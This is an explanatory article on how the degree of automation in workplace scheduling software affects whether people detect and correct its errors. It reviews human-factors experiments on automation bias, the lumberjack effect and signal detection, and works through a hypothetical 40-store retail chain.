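# How the level of automation affects the detection and correction of errors in workplace decision systems

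## What does it mean to automate more of a workplace decision?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of the work that human managers traditionally did, such as drawing up rotas, handing out tasks, tracking hours, calculating pay, scoring performance and recommending discipline. This software ranges from tools that only display a number for a manager to consider to systems that act without anyone's approval, and much of it uses no artificial intelligence. It makes mistakes, as managers do. How many of them people catch, and how soon, depends partly on how much of the decision the software performs.

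Such tools are already common. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). According to a later OECD summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said that their firm had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

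Those numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. The survey counted a firm as an adopter if it reported any of fifteen uses, such as allocating work schedules. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that another European survey, with different wording, put the share of firms at only 14.5%. EPRS adds that most current tools assist managers and do not fully automate their decisions. So we can tell very little from adoption figures about *how much* firms automate, because a firm whose managers glance at a weekly sales forecast counts the same as one whose software sends workers home early.

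### Levels and stages

The standard vocabulary for describing how much of a decision is automated comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The scale was meant to replace the popular view that a system was either automated or not.

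The scale has ten levels. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 2, it "suggests many alternative ways to do the task", in the wording on the aviation-safety website SKYbrary. At successively higher levels, the computer narrows the options, then recommends one, then carries it out if a person approves, then carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time. At the top level, it chooses and acts without human involvement. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to pick, but Sheridan and Verplank never meant it to, according to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

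A bigger limitation is that the levels mostly describe the moment of choice, and a good deal happens before and after that. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a decision process into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

1. Acquiring information. In a shop this means collecting till receipts, leave requests and staff availability.
2. Analysing it, for instance by turning past sales into a forecast of customers per half-hour.
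3. Selecting an action: who works when.
4. Carrying it out, which means publishing the rota, notifying staff and moving people around on the day.

The levels at different stages are largely independent. A fully automatic forecast can feed a rota that a manager writes by hand.

A system's profile gives its level of automation at each stage, from 0 (people do everything) to 3 (the software does everything). A tool that collects data and forecasts by itself, but leaves the rest to the manager, has the profile (3, 3, 0, 0). A tool that also drafts a rota and sends it out once the manager approves might be (3, 3, 1, 1). The second tool has a higher *degree of automation* because its level is higher at some stages and lower at none. By convention, researchers also count automating a later stage as more automation than automating an earlier one to the same level.

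This rule can rank only some pairs of systems, and it doesn't measure how far apart they are. Suppose product A produces a single forecast that the manager cannot edit, then leaves the rota to her (3, 3, 0, 0). Product B offers her several forecasts to choose from, then suggests a few possible rotas (3, 1, 1, 0). The rule cannot rank these two, because A does more of the analysis and B does some of the selecting. Ranking them would require knowing how much analysis a given amount of selection is worth, and nobody has a credible way to work that out. The digits don't help because they record only order, so 3 is more than 1 but not three times as much. It therefore makes no sense to call one system "twice as automated" as another, or to say that errors rise by so much per unit of automation. A finding about "more automation" applies only to pairs of systems that the rule can rank.

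### Forty stores, four versions

Imagine a retail chain with 40 stores and 2,000 shifts a week, or 50 shifts per store. It posts each rota two weeks ahead. Its scheduling software comes in four versions:

- The *forecast version* shows the store manager how many customers to expect. The manager writes the rota.
- The *approval version* drafts the whole rota, and nothing goes out until the manager approves it.
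- The *objection version* drafts the rota and publishes it after 24 hours unless the manager objects.
- The *autonomous version* publishes at once. During the day it also moves people between tasks, cuts or extends shifts and calls in cover, all by itself.

The chain is hypothetical, but the first two versions are close to what vendors sell. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public websites of 38 scheduling products and found features for forecasting demand, allocating breaks, recommending shifts and flagging shifts that would violate a rule.

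These four versions have a clear order, since each leaves the manager less to do than the one before. The software starts to select actions at the step from the forecast version to the approval version, and laboratory experiments find that the consequences of a failure worsen most at this step. The autonomous version removes the manager's veto, but it also makes same-day changes, which the other versions leave to people in the store. If it produced more errors than the objection version, some of the difference might come from its making more decisions.

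| Version | Who could notice an error before staff see the rota | Who could notice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The manager, while writing each shift | Staff and manager, in the two weeks before the shifts |
| Approval | The manager, while reading the draft | Staff and manager, in the same two weeks |
| Objection | The manager, if she looks within 24 hours | Staff and manager, in the same two weeks |
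| Autonomous | Nobody in the store | Staff and manager, in the two weeks for the published rota; the worker and the supervisor, within minutes, for same-day changes |

Whether the manager notices an error depends as much on what she is doing at the time as on how long she has. With the forecast version, she writes the rota herself and handles all 50 shifts, so she does much of the checking as she goes. She may know that the road outside will be closed on Thursday, and planning Thursday's shifts gives her a chance to remember it. With the approval version, checking is a separate task that she can skip by approving the rota with one click. With the objection version, the rota takes effect unless she objects, so she may not check it at all if she is on holiday. Under any version, head office could use payroll data to spot problems that no single store could, such as overtime gradually rising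 in thirty stores at once, though probably weeks later. Under all four versions, some errors will reach the person who has to work the shift.

A person *overrides* the software by changing or rejecting its decision or recommendation. A manager with the power to override may use it badly or never use it.

Reviewers' mistakes also have standard names. An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a manager who is used to seeing an alert when two shifts are too close together may miss a short gap when no alert appears. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation. For example, the draft schedules only two cashiers for the Saturday of the street festival, and the manager approves it despite knowing about the festival. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard,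 attributes both errors to *automation bias*, the habit of relying on the software's output as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information.

Only a reviewer can make an omission or commission error. Nobody reviews the autonomous version's rota before it goes out, so a bad shift can reach staff without a manager making either error. Fewer of these errors might mean that reviewers have improved or that the company has stopped reviewing rotas.

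### Where a wrong shift comes from

Suppose a cashier finds a shift on her schedule that should not be there. The fault could lie in the input data, the forecast, a coded rule or the objective.

The simplest errors come from wrong input data. For example, a store employee said in March that she has classes on Tuesday evenings, but nobody updated her record. The scheduling software worked correctly from that record and gave her a Tuesday evening shift. She will notice the error immediately and her manager might, but an analyst at head office almost certainly won't.

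A forecast can be wrong even when the data are good. For example, the model may have based its forecast on the same week last year, although Easter falls in a different week this year. The manager's local knowledge is most useful in such cases. Every forecast is off by some amount, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as an error. If the software predicted 400 customers and 420 came, few people would call that an error.

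Wrongly coded rules are harder to see from inside a store. Between 2015 and 2023, several US cities and one state adopted Fair Workweek laws, which Lynn and colleagues summarise. Employers generally have to give about two weeks' notice of schedules, pay extra for late changes, and leave a minimum rest between shifts on consecutive days, which ranges from 9 to 11 hours depending on the place. Suppose the software applies 9 hours everywhere, but the cashier's city requires 11. If she closes the store at 10.30 in the evening and opens it at 8 the next morning, she has nine and a half hours between shifts, so the software shows no alert even though her employer has broken the law.

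There are reasons to expect errors like this. Lynn and colleagues interviewed 38 people who deal with these laws, including regulators, employers' lawyers, scheduling managers and workers. They concluded that official guidance is often too imprecise for developers to turn into software requirements, and that vendors may lack a financial reason to build in one city's rules. Some exceptions also depend on facts that a rota doesn't contain. For example, an employer owes no extra pay for a late change if the worker agreed to it in writing, so the software needs a reliable record of these agreements. Of the 38 product websites, 32 advertised help with labour-law compliance, but none disclosed how the features worked, so a store manager would have little information for checking how the software applies the rest rule.

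Finally, suppose the chain has set the software's objective as meeting forecast demand at the lowest wage cost. The software splits the cashier's two regular eight-hour shifts into four short ones, on days that change every week. Her record is correct, the forecast is accurate, and the schedule is legal and meets the objective the chain set.

### An error by whose standard?

Whether the cashier's four short shifts are an error depends on the standard used. They match the specification and may suit the store. Even with no bug in the software, though, they could be a disaster for her, because she can't arrange childcare or take a second job around days that keep changing. Lynn and colleagues note that predictive features, which let managers adjust staffing to sales and customer demand, can produce unstable schedules like hers, with consequences for workers' health and for their children. They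 recall a mother who told the New York Times, in a story about scheduling software at Starbucks, that she felt her schedule controlled her life.

Any count of errors therefore depends on the standard used, which could be what the specification required, what the law required, what the store turned out to need, or what staff had asked for. In a hypothetical week of 2,000 shifts, an auditor might find 10 that depart from the specification, 60 that break a rest rule, and 300 that ignore the hours people said they could work. The vendor could correctly report an error rate of 0.5%, and the union could correctly report 15%.

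The standard also determines who can notice an error. A manager who compares the draft with the specification will never find a fault in the specification, however carefully she reads. She needs a different standard or a complaint from a worker to find one.

### Noticing, correcting and repairing

*Detection* means that somebody notices an error, and the *detection rate* is the share of the software's errors that someone notices within a given time limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a month of draft rotas under the approval version contains 100 errors. Managers notice 60 before publication, staff notice another 30 before the shifts begin, and the payroll department finds 5 more at the end of the month. The detection rate is 60% by publication, 90% by the start of the shifts and 95% by the end of the month. By the time staff catch an error, they may have rearranged their week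 around the wrong rota, and in a city with a Fair Workweek law the late change can cost the employer extra pay. For the autonomous version's same-day changes, a useful time limit might be ten minutes.

*Correction* changes a single decision. The manager sees that the cashier has nine and a half hours between shifts and gives the morning shift to someone else.

*Remediation* is everything done after an error comes to light, including that correction. Someone also has to change the setting so that the software stops producing short gaps, search the records of every store in the city for other people it affected, pay them what they are owed, and make sure that the software is updated when the law next changes. A manager can notice the problem and swap the cashier's shift in five minutes without any of this happening, and her colleagues at other stores will then keep opening on too little sleep.

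The FAA standard divides fault handling in aviation systems more finely, into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation. Diagnosis is the useful addition for a store, because a manager who thinks the short gap is a one-off will only swap the shift, while one who recognises a wrong setting has a reason to call head office. Head office staff may not think the problem is theirs, however. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers whose firms use these tools reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a concern, making it the most common one.

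## How do error rates and detection change as more is automated?

In laboratory experiments, people who work with more automation usually do better while the software works and often do worse when it breaks down. Few researchers have separately measured whether they also notice fewer of the software's individual mistakes, so that is less clear.

The broadest controlled evidence is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) from 2014. It covers 18 experiments in which people did tasks such as supervising simulated air traffic, drones or industrial plants, with at least two degrees of automation to compare. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the pattern they found there the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

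The experiments measured *routine performance*, which is how well people and software do together while the software works as intended, and *return-to-manual performance*, which is how well people do the task themselves after the software has stopped or failed. Some also measured *situation awareness*, which is how well people know the current state of what they are supervising, such as whether a valve is open.

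### How to read the correlations

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers could not average how much better or worse people did. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, then used Kendall's tau to calculate how well the two rankings agreed.

Tau compares conditions two at a time. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation performs better and disagrees if it performs worse. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The four versions of the retail chain's scheduling software make six pairs. If more automation went with better rotas in five pairs and worse ones in the sixth, tau would be (5 − 1)/6, or about .67. A tau of 1 means every step up in automation improved performance, and −1 means every step made it worse.

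The researchers then averaged the taus across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau | One-tailed p | Taus above, near and below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 | 12, 3, 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 | 2, 4, 5 |

The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if automation made no difference. A one-tailed test counts only results in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. Earlier experiments on this question had found effects in both directions, which makes a one-tailed test harder to defend. Doubling the figures gives the more usual two-tailed p-values of .001 for routine performance, .062 for return-to-manual performance and .098 for situation awareness. Only the improvement in routine performance is significant at the conventional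 5% level.

More automation may still make people perform worse, because the ranking method probably hid some of the declines. The researchers gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. A small experiment in which people did noticeably worse with more automation could therefore enter the average as a zero. So the many zeros mix experiments in which automation had no effect with experiments that had too few participants to show one.

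Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If more automation reliably delays people, tau is −1 whether the delay is one second or one minute. The average of −.337 therefore means that performance after a breakdown tended to get worse as automation increased, with plenty of exceptions. The size of the decline is unknown, so the figure shouldn't be read as a one-third drop in performance.

### Taking over is different from noticing

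If the chain's scheduling software crashes and the manager has to write the next rota from scratch, return-to-manual performance is how well she does it. The failure is easy to detect because the screen is blank.

With the cashier's illegally short gap between shifts, the software keeps running and shows no alert, so the manager has to notice the gap before she can fix it. Someone very good at writing rotas by hand could still approve one with that gap.

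The meta-analysis mostly concerns complete breakdowns of the automation. Its return-to-manual measure covers cases where participants had to go back to doing the whole task themselves. It has no separate measure of detection. Where an experiment recorded omission or commission errors, the researchers counted them as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with other indicators, such as questionnaires and quizzes about the state of the system. The closest thing to a detection rate is therefore part of the situation awareness measure, which has the weakest average in the table.

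### Does the step to choosing actions matter most?

The best-known practical conclusion from the meta-analysis concerns the step from automation that only analyses information to automation that also selects an action. In the store, this is the step from the forecast version to the approval version. Six of the 18 experiments compared these two levels. Their average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, so both the benefit and the harm looked much larger than in the full set. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation, and they lose that awareness when the software chooses for them.

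The explanation is plausible, but the −.90 figure is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing the main results, and only two of the six experiments, both from the same Berlin research group, measured return-to-manual performance. In one of them, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the decline happened at a later step.

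In that experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, they had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand for the minute that the repair took. There were four groups of 14:

- A manual group worked without help.
- A *diagnosis aid* named the fault and left the rest to the student.
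- An *advice aid* named the fault and listed what to do about it.
- A *full aid* did everything itself once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan.

Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. Three of the groups had their aids in the middle three blocks.

When the aids were right, students who had one correctly diagnosed close to 100% of ordinary faults, compared with 91% in the manual group. Students with the full aid took about 21 seconds to send the correct repair order, compared with 28 seconds for those with either of the other aids.

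In the last block, all three groups worked without their aids and diagnosed faults as well as they had at the start. Only students who had used the full aid got worse at anything, and they were only slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within its target range. Students who had used the diagnosis aid or the advice aid had kept doing this task by hand, and they had improved since the first block. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and the difference was significant only when they compared the full-aid group with the other two groups combined.

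So students did not improve at the one thing the full aid had been doing for them. They took over equally well after the diagnosis aid and the advice aid, so automating the choice of action had no measurable effect here. Yet this experiment is half of the evidence behind the −.90. The three aids make three pairs, with one tie and two pairs in which more automation went with worse performance. After a correction for the tie, tau is −.816, and it would be the same if the drop had occurred between the diagnosis aid and the advice aid instead.

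### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Manzey and colleagues also tested a case closer to the manager's problem, in which the aids gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones in a row. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfectly reliable and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. The readings on the screen contradicted the wrong diagnosis.

Many students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students in each group, 6 did so with the diagnosis aid, 7 with the advice aid and 5 with the full aid. In the manual group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Manzey and colleagues had predicted more of these commission errors at higher degrees of automation, but they found no significant difference between the aid groups.

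The difference between having an aid and not having one is large. The comparison between aids is much less informative because each group had 14 students, so a single student changes a group's result by 7 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points in either direction.

Students showed some signs of checking the full aid less. They accepted its diagnoses faster, and for the most complicated faults they skipped more of the necessary checks. But less checking doesn't fully explain why students followed the wrong diagnosis, because 11 of the 18 who did had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

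Manzey and colleagues summarise two other experiments that did find that wrong advice does more harm at higher degrees of automation. In one, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tailplane. One aid told them where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. When the aids were right, both increased the number of correct decisions. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mostly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

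Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found something similar for military command-and-control decisions. They compared an aid that only supplied information with three that supported the decision itself to different extents. All four aids improved performance when accurate. Bad advice made people's decisions less accurate, especially when the aid recommended one option as the best.

These results fit the idea that the step to automating the selection of actions matters. Chance might explain why the Berlin experiment did not show this. Another possible explanation is that all three Berlin aids made the same mistake in the diagnosis and presented it in the same way, differing only in what they did afterwards.

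If the forecast doesn't account for Easter, the store manager sees the same wrong number whether she writes the rota herself or approves a draft. She may well build an otherwise sensible rota around it. Letting her choose the shifts mainly protects against mistakes in how the software turns a forecast into shifts, and may do little about a bad forecast.

### A result in the other direction

Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) compared two aids in essentially the same life-support simulation that the Berlin group used. One diagnosed the fault and recommended actions but left the operator to carry them out. The other resembled the objection version of the scheduling software, carrying out its plan unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. According to Manzey and colleagues, operators with this more automated aid did better after a complete breakdown, apparently because they had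 spent more time checking its diagnoses.

This doesn't show that letting software act by default makes people careful, because the veto aid made operators wait for a fixed interval, which gave them time to check. Operators were also under different time pressure with the other aid, and everyone was improving with practice. A store manager with 24 hours to object doesn't have to wait at the screen and can spend the whole day on something else.

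Accounts of this research also conflict. Manzey and colleagues cite the 2002 experiment in their introduction as evidence that more automation can help, but in their discussion they say it found takeover effects comparable to their own. The meta-analysis includes two reports by Lorenz's group from that year, with return-to-manual taus of −.333 and .333. The safest conclusion from these reports is that the pattern has exceptions, and that the time people have for checking may matter as much as the degree of automation.

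### Fewer errors in total, fewer caught

Commission errors are only part of the total, so an aid can reduce the number of errors even when people are bad at spotting its mistakes. In the block of the Berlin experiment that included a wrong diagnosis, students with aids got nearly all of the six ordinary faults right, and 24 of 42 (57%) were right about the seventh, which the aid had misdiagnosed. By a rough calculation, they were correct about 94% of the time overall, compared with about 91% for the manual group.

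Students with an aid did at least as well as students without one, even in the block where the aid failed. On these figures, an aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people did better without it. This estimate assumes that people keep following 43% of the aid's mistakes, which is probably too pessimistic for an aid that is wrong so often, since people who see an aid fail tend to check it more.

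An employer could therefore automate more and truthfully report fewer errors, while the people checking the software catch a smaller share of its errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the software is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad.

### A larger and newer test

The experiments in the meta-analysis are more than a decade old, and many were small. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested 204 students on simulated air traffic control, 102 at each of two degrees of automation.

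The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that were going to pass too close and move one of them to another altitude. The less automated aid highlighted every pair on converging paths at the same altitude, including pairs that would narrowly miss, and left the student to decide which were dangerous. The more automated aid moved an aircraft automatically. Both aids dealt with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six without warning.

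Griffiths and colleagues call the response to these misses return-to-manual performance, although the software kept running rather than breaking down completely. The students had to notice what it had overlooked, and not noticing was an omission error. The experiment therefore comes closer to measuring detection than most of the earlier work.

Students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed than students with the less automated aid, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = .46). But there was no significant difference in how many of the missed conflicts the two groups resolved (p = .14).

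A twelve-second delay in noticing an error can matter a lot in air traffic control, but it doesn't matter for a rota published two weeks ahead, as long as somebody finds the mistake. Delay could matter when the autonomous version makes same-day changes, because a worker may already have gone home by the time her supervisor looks.

Students with the highlighting aid, the less automated of the two, more often intervened in pairs that were not going to conflict (*d* = .63). With either aid, students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they felt busier than usual, and each extra point on a ten-point workload scale reduced the odds by a factor of about 1.75. Similarly, a manager may do worse at approving rotas during the Saturday rush than on a quiet Tuesday, whichever version she uses.

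### Do experienced professionals show the same pattern?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used only students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in settings like nuclear control rooms, looked at the other four separately in their 2018 critique, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They argue that results from simple laboratory tasks don't carry over to complex work.

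The four experiments give little support to the lumberjack effect. In Sarter and Schroeder's study, airline pilots performed better on routine tasks with more automation, as expected. For air traffic controllers, and for military personnel in one drone experiment, the correlation between automation and performance was zero on every measure. In another drone experiment, more automation went with worse routine performance (tau = −.816).

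However, these results aren't strong evidence against the effect either. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured return-to-manual performance, so the other three could not have shown the main drawback. The samples were also tiny, with six participants in one drone experiment and three per condition in the other. The 20 controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but not significantly (p = .14), and the ranking method recorded that difference as zero.

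Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews followed operating procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of automation in the system that guided them through the steps. More automation did not reduce their workload or make them worse at handling failures, and their measured situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that practitioners should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

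Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the plant had failed rather than the automation. A valve stuck open while the procedure software kept working as designed. Software built to help crews manage faults could well help them with a stuck valve, but that is little evidence of how they would perform when the software itself gives a wrong instruction or becomes unavailable.

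Both kinds of failure matter for workplace software. If a flood closes the road to the store after the software has drafted a correct rota, the manager has to deal with a problem outside the software, as the nuclear crews did. If the software has the wrong rest rule, she has to catch a mistake in the software itself, and the nuclear experiment provides almost no evidence of how well she would do that.

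The measure of situation awareness was also weak. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant readings had been, but a crew could know that a valve mattered without having known at the time that it was open. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings showed more "out-of-the-loop" problems as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures showed no effect.

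Another limitation is that every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so after the first one the crews had good reason to expect another. The crews also had no competing task to distract them, and distraction is thought to be one of the main ways automation causes harm.

Together, these objections are strong enough that the nuclear experiment cannot refute the lumberjack effect. But they aren't evidence that the effect holds for professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept "remains an open issue". They note that aviation accident reports often cite a loss of situation awareness, which is evidence that experienced pilots can lose track of what their automation is doing. But we can't tell from these reports how much the risk rises with the degree of automation, because they leave out the flights on which a pilot noticed in time.

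Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that ranking whole systems by degree of automation may not describe real work very well. They cite a US aviation working group that looked at airlines with policies based on fixed levels of automation. Several of the airlines dropped the levels after some experience, because pilots switch individual functions on and off in combinations that do not fit a single scale. A store may similarly combine automatic break times, a forecast that the manager edits, and shift swaps that staff arrange among themselves.

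### From a simulator to a rota

A store manager differs from both the students and the nuclear crews. She knows her staff and customers far better than a student knows a space capsule after a day's training, but she may have had no training in how the software can fail. Users of generative AI may differ even more from the people studied. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (catlab, 2026) points out that researchers established effects like the lumberjack effect in trained operators doing bounded tasks, while generative AI performs all four stages of a task for people with no training. It is not yet known whether the effects stay the same, grow or change form.

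The finding that people follow wrong advice they had the means to reject probably carries over best. It appeared in both airline pilots and students, and in Berlin even after an explicit warning. It doesn't depend on split-second timing, since the students could open the contradicting readings before they sent a repair order. The 43% figure comes from one wrong diagnosis in one simulator, so it shouldn't be used to predict what share of bad shifts managers would approve.

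Two differences suggest that managers could do worse than the students. In the air traffic experiment, the software missed one conflict in five, so the students were often reminded to watch it. If the chain's 8,000 shifts a month contain 100 errors, only one shift in 80 is wrong, and a manager could approve several weeks of rotas without seeing a reason to check more closely. The students also had all the evidence they needed on their screens, while a manager has to remember much of what she needs, such as which two colleagues cannot work together.

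Other differences are in her favour. She has hours or days to check, she can ask people, and staff who dislike their shifts will tell her. None of these experiments had anyone who would complain like this, so a problem was caught only if the person at the controls noticed it.

There is least evidence about what happens over months. The Berlin students used their aids for two hours before they had to work without them. A manager on the approval version might go a year without writing a rota, and a new manager might never have written one. This would very likely make an outage harder to handle, but an experiment that lasts an afternoon or two cannot show how much harder, or how quickly managers would regain the skill.

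## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps them?

A manager can approve a bad shift because she didn't check it, because she checked it but missed the problem, or because she saw the problem and trusted the software anyway. The remedy depends on the cause. Another hour for reviewing may help a manager who skips checks, but it probably won't help one who reads every line while thinking about something else.

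Manzey and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in a second experiment with their space-capsule simulation. All 88 engineering students used the full aid, the most automated of the three. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. They compared the answers with a log of the student's mouse clicks.

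Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed to check it.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that a nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was well below normal.
- One had opened the readings, remembered them correctly and accepted the diagnosis regardless. He could not give a clear reason.

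The six who skipped readings showed *complacency*, meaning checking automated output less than its actual reliability justifies. Manzey and colleagues call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". Ordinary forgetfulness doesn't explain it, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering the readings.

Eleven people are too few to show how common each pattern would be among store managers, but the group's first experiment had similar results. Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 errors followed a complete check. In the first, students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had on correct diagnoses. So a log showing that a manager opened every page of a rota is weak evidence that she checked it.

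One possible remedy is to ask the reviewer a question she can answer only by checking the schedule carefully, such as what the shortest gap between two shifts is that week. None of these experiments tested this remedy.

### What people learn from seeing the software fail

The experiment did test another remedy, which was to let students see the aid fail early. Half of the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half saw only correct ones until the end. Of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure, 9 (20%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 (5%) who had.

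This large drop followed a single bad experience and seems to have come from a lasting change in behaviour. In the longer, two-hour session, students who had seen an early failure went on to open 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the rest. After the failure, their trust in the aid gradually rose again over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking.

Manzey and colleagues had also expected students to become more careless as they saw more correct diagnoses, because each correct answer raises trust and skipping a check has no bad consequences until the software fails. But students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen 5. Two hours may be too short for this kind of carelessness to develop.

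The benefit also depends on which failure people have seen. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 23 students with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. For about half of the students, the alarm missed two of the ten faults during training, while the others trained with an aid that made no errors. Both groups had heard that the aid could fail and that they should check the system.

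In the test that followed, the alarm first failed at the tenth fault. Of the students who had trained with a perfect aid, 80% overlooked that fault (an omission error), compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. At the second missed alarm, the rates were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second group had from training.

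Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, every student had seen the alarm fail at least twice. They had learned to distrust the alarm but still trusted the diagnoses. In earlier work by the same researchers, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system any more closely when the alarm was silent.

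A manager who once found a cashier booked in two places may afterward check carefully for double bookings but still miss too short a rest between shifts. A company that trains managers with examples of failure probably needs an example of each kind of fault.

These experiments also show that a single figure for automation bias means little. In another experiment by the Berlin group, only 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with up to about 75% in other versions of the same simulation with participants from similar backgrounds.

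In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both experts and novices show it. This is consistent with the drop from 20% to 5%, because experiencing the relevant failure reduced errors without eliminating them. Telling people to be careful did little in any of these experiments.

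### Why most warnings turn out to be false

Suppose the chain adds a tool that flags suspicious shifts for the manager to look at. The tool flags 80% of the shifts that are wrong and 5% of the shifts that are fine. If 10 out of 1,000 shifts are wrong, it flags 8 of those 10, along with about 50 of the 990 that are fine. Only 8 of the roughly 58 flagged shifts, or 14%, are actually wrong.

*Signal detection theory* is the standard way to analyse such a task. It treats each shift as suspicious to some degree. Bad shifts look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound shifts look odd and some bad ones look normal. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the groups are. The *threshold* is how suspicious a shift must look before the reviewer or tool raises an alarm.

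If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, we can calculate sensitivity, written *d′*, as

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of sound shifts flagged)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the tool, this is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. The bad shifts look, on average, two and a half standard deviations more suspicious than the sound ones. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and trades one kind of mistake for the other:

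| Threshold | Errors flagged, out of 10 | Sound shifts flagged, out of 990 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 198 | 5% |
| Original | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| High | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |

Even with the high threshold, almost two-thirds of the flags are false, and the tool now misses nearly half of the errors. So many flags are false because errors are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 shifts were wrong, the same tool at its original threshold would produce 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 64% of the flags would be correct.

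A store with 50 shifts a week takes 20 weeks to get through 1,000 shifts. Its manager would see about three flags a week, and a real one roughly every two and a half weeks. When she opens a false flag, she finds out within minutes that she has wasted her time, but if she ignores a real one, she may hear about it weeks later or never. So she mostly learns from experience that flags don't matter. If she ends up opening one flag in four at random, she will see only 2 of the 8 flagged errors. The share of errors caught falls from 80% to 20%, although the tool works as well as before.

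At five minutes per flag, she spends almost five hours finding eight errors, or 36 minutes for each, so she isn't necessarily being lazy if she ignores some flags. That time is clearly worth spending on an illegal rest gap, but probably not on a lunch break scheduled ten minutes late. If the tool flags both in the same way, she learns to ignore both. The chain could stop flagging trivial problems, or it could make the tool better at telling errors from sound shifts. If it still caught 80% of errors but flagged only 1% of sound shifts, 45% of its flags would be real.

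A simple, separate program can greatly improve sensitivity to some errors. For example, a program with the right rule can check almost perfectly whether two shifts are at least 11 hours apart, because the check only takes subtraction. People are more useful for errors that no rule captures, such as a new employee left to work alone on a Saturday.

### How reliable does the software look from a store?

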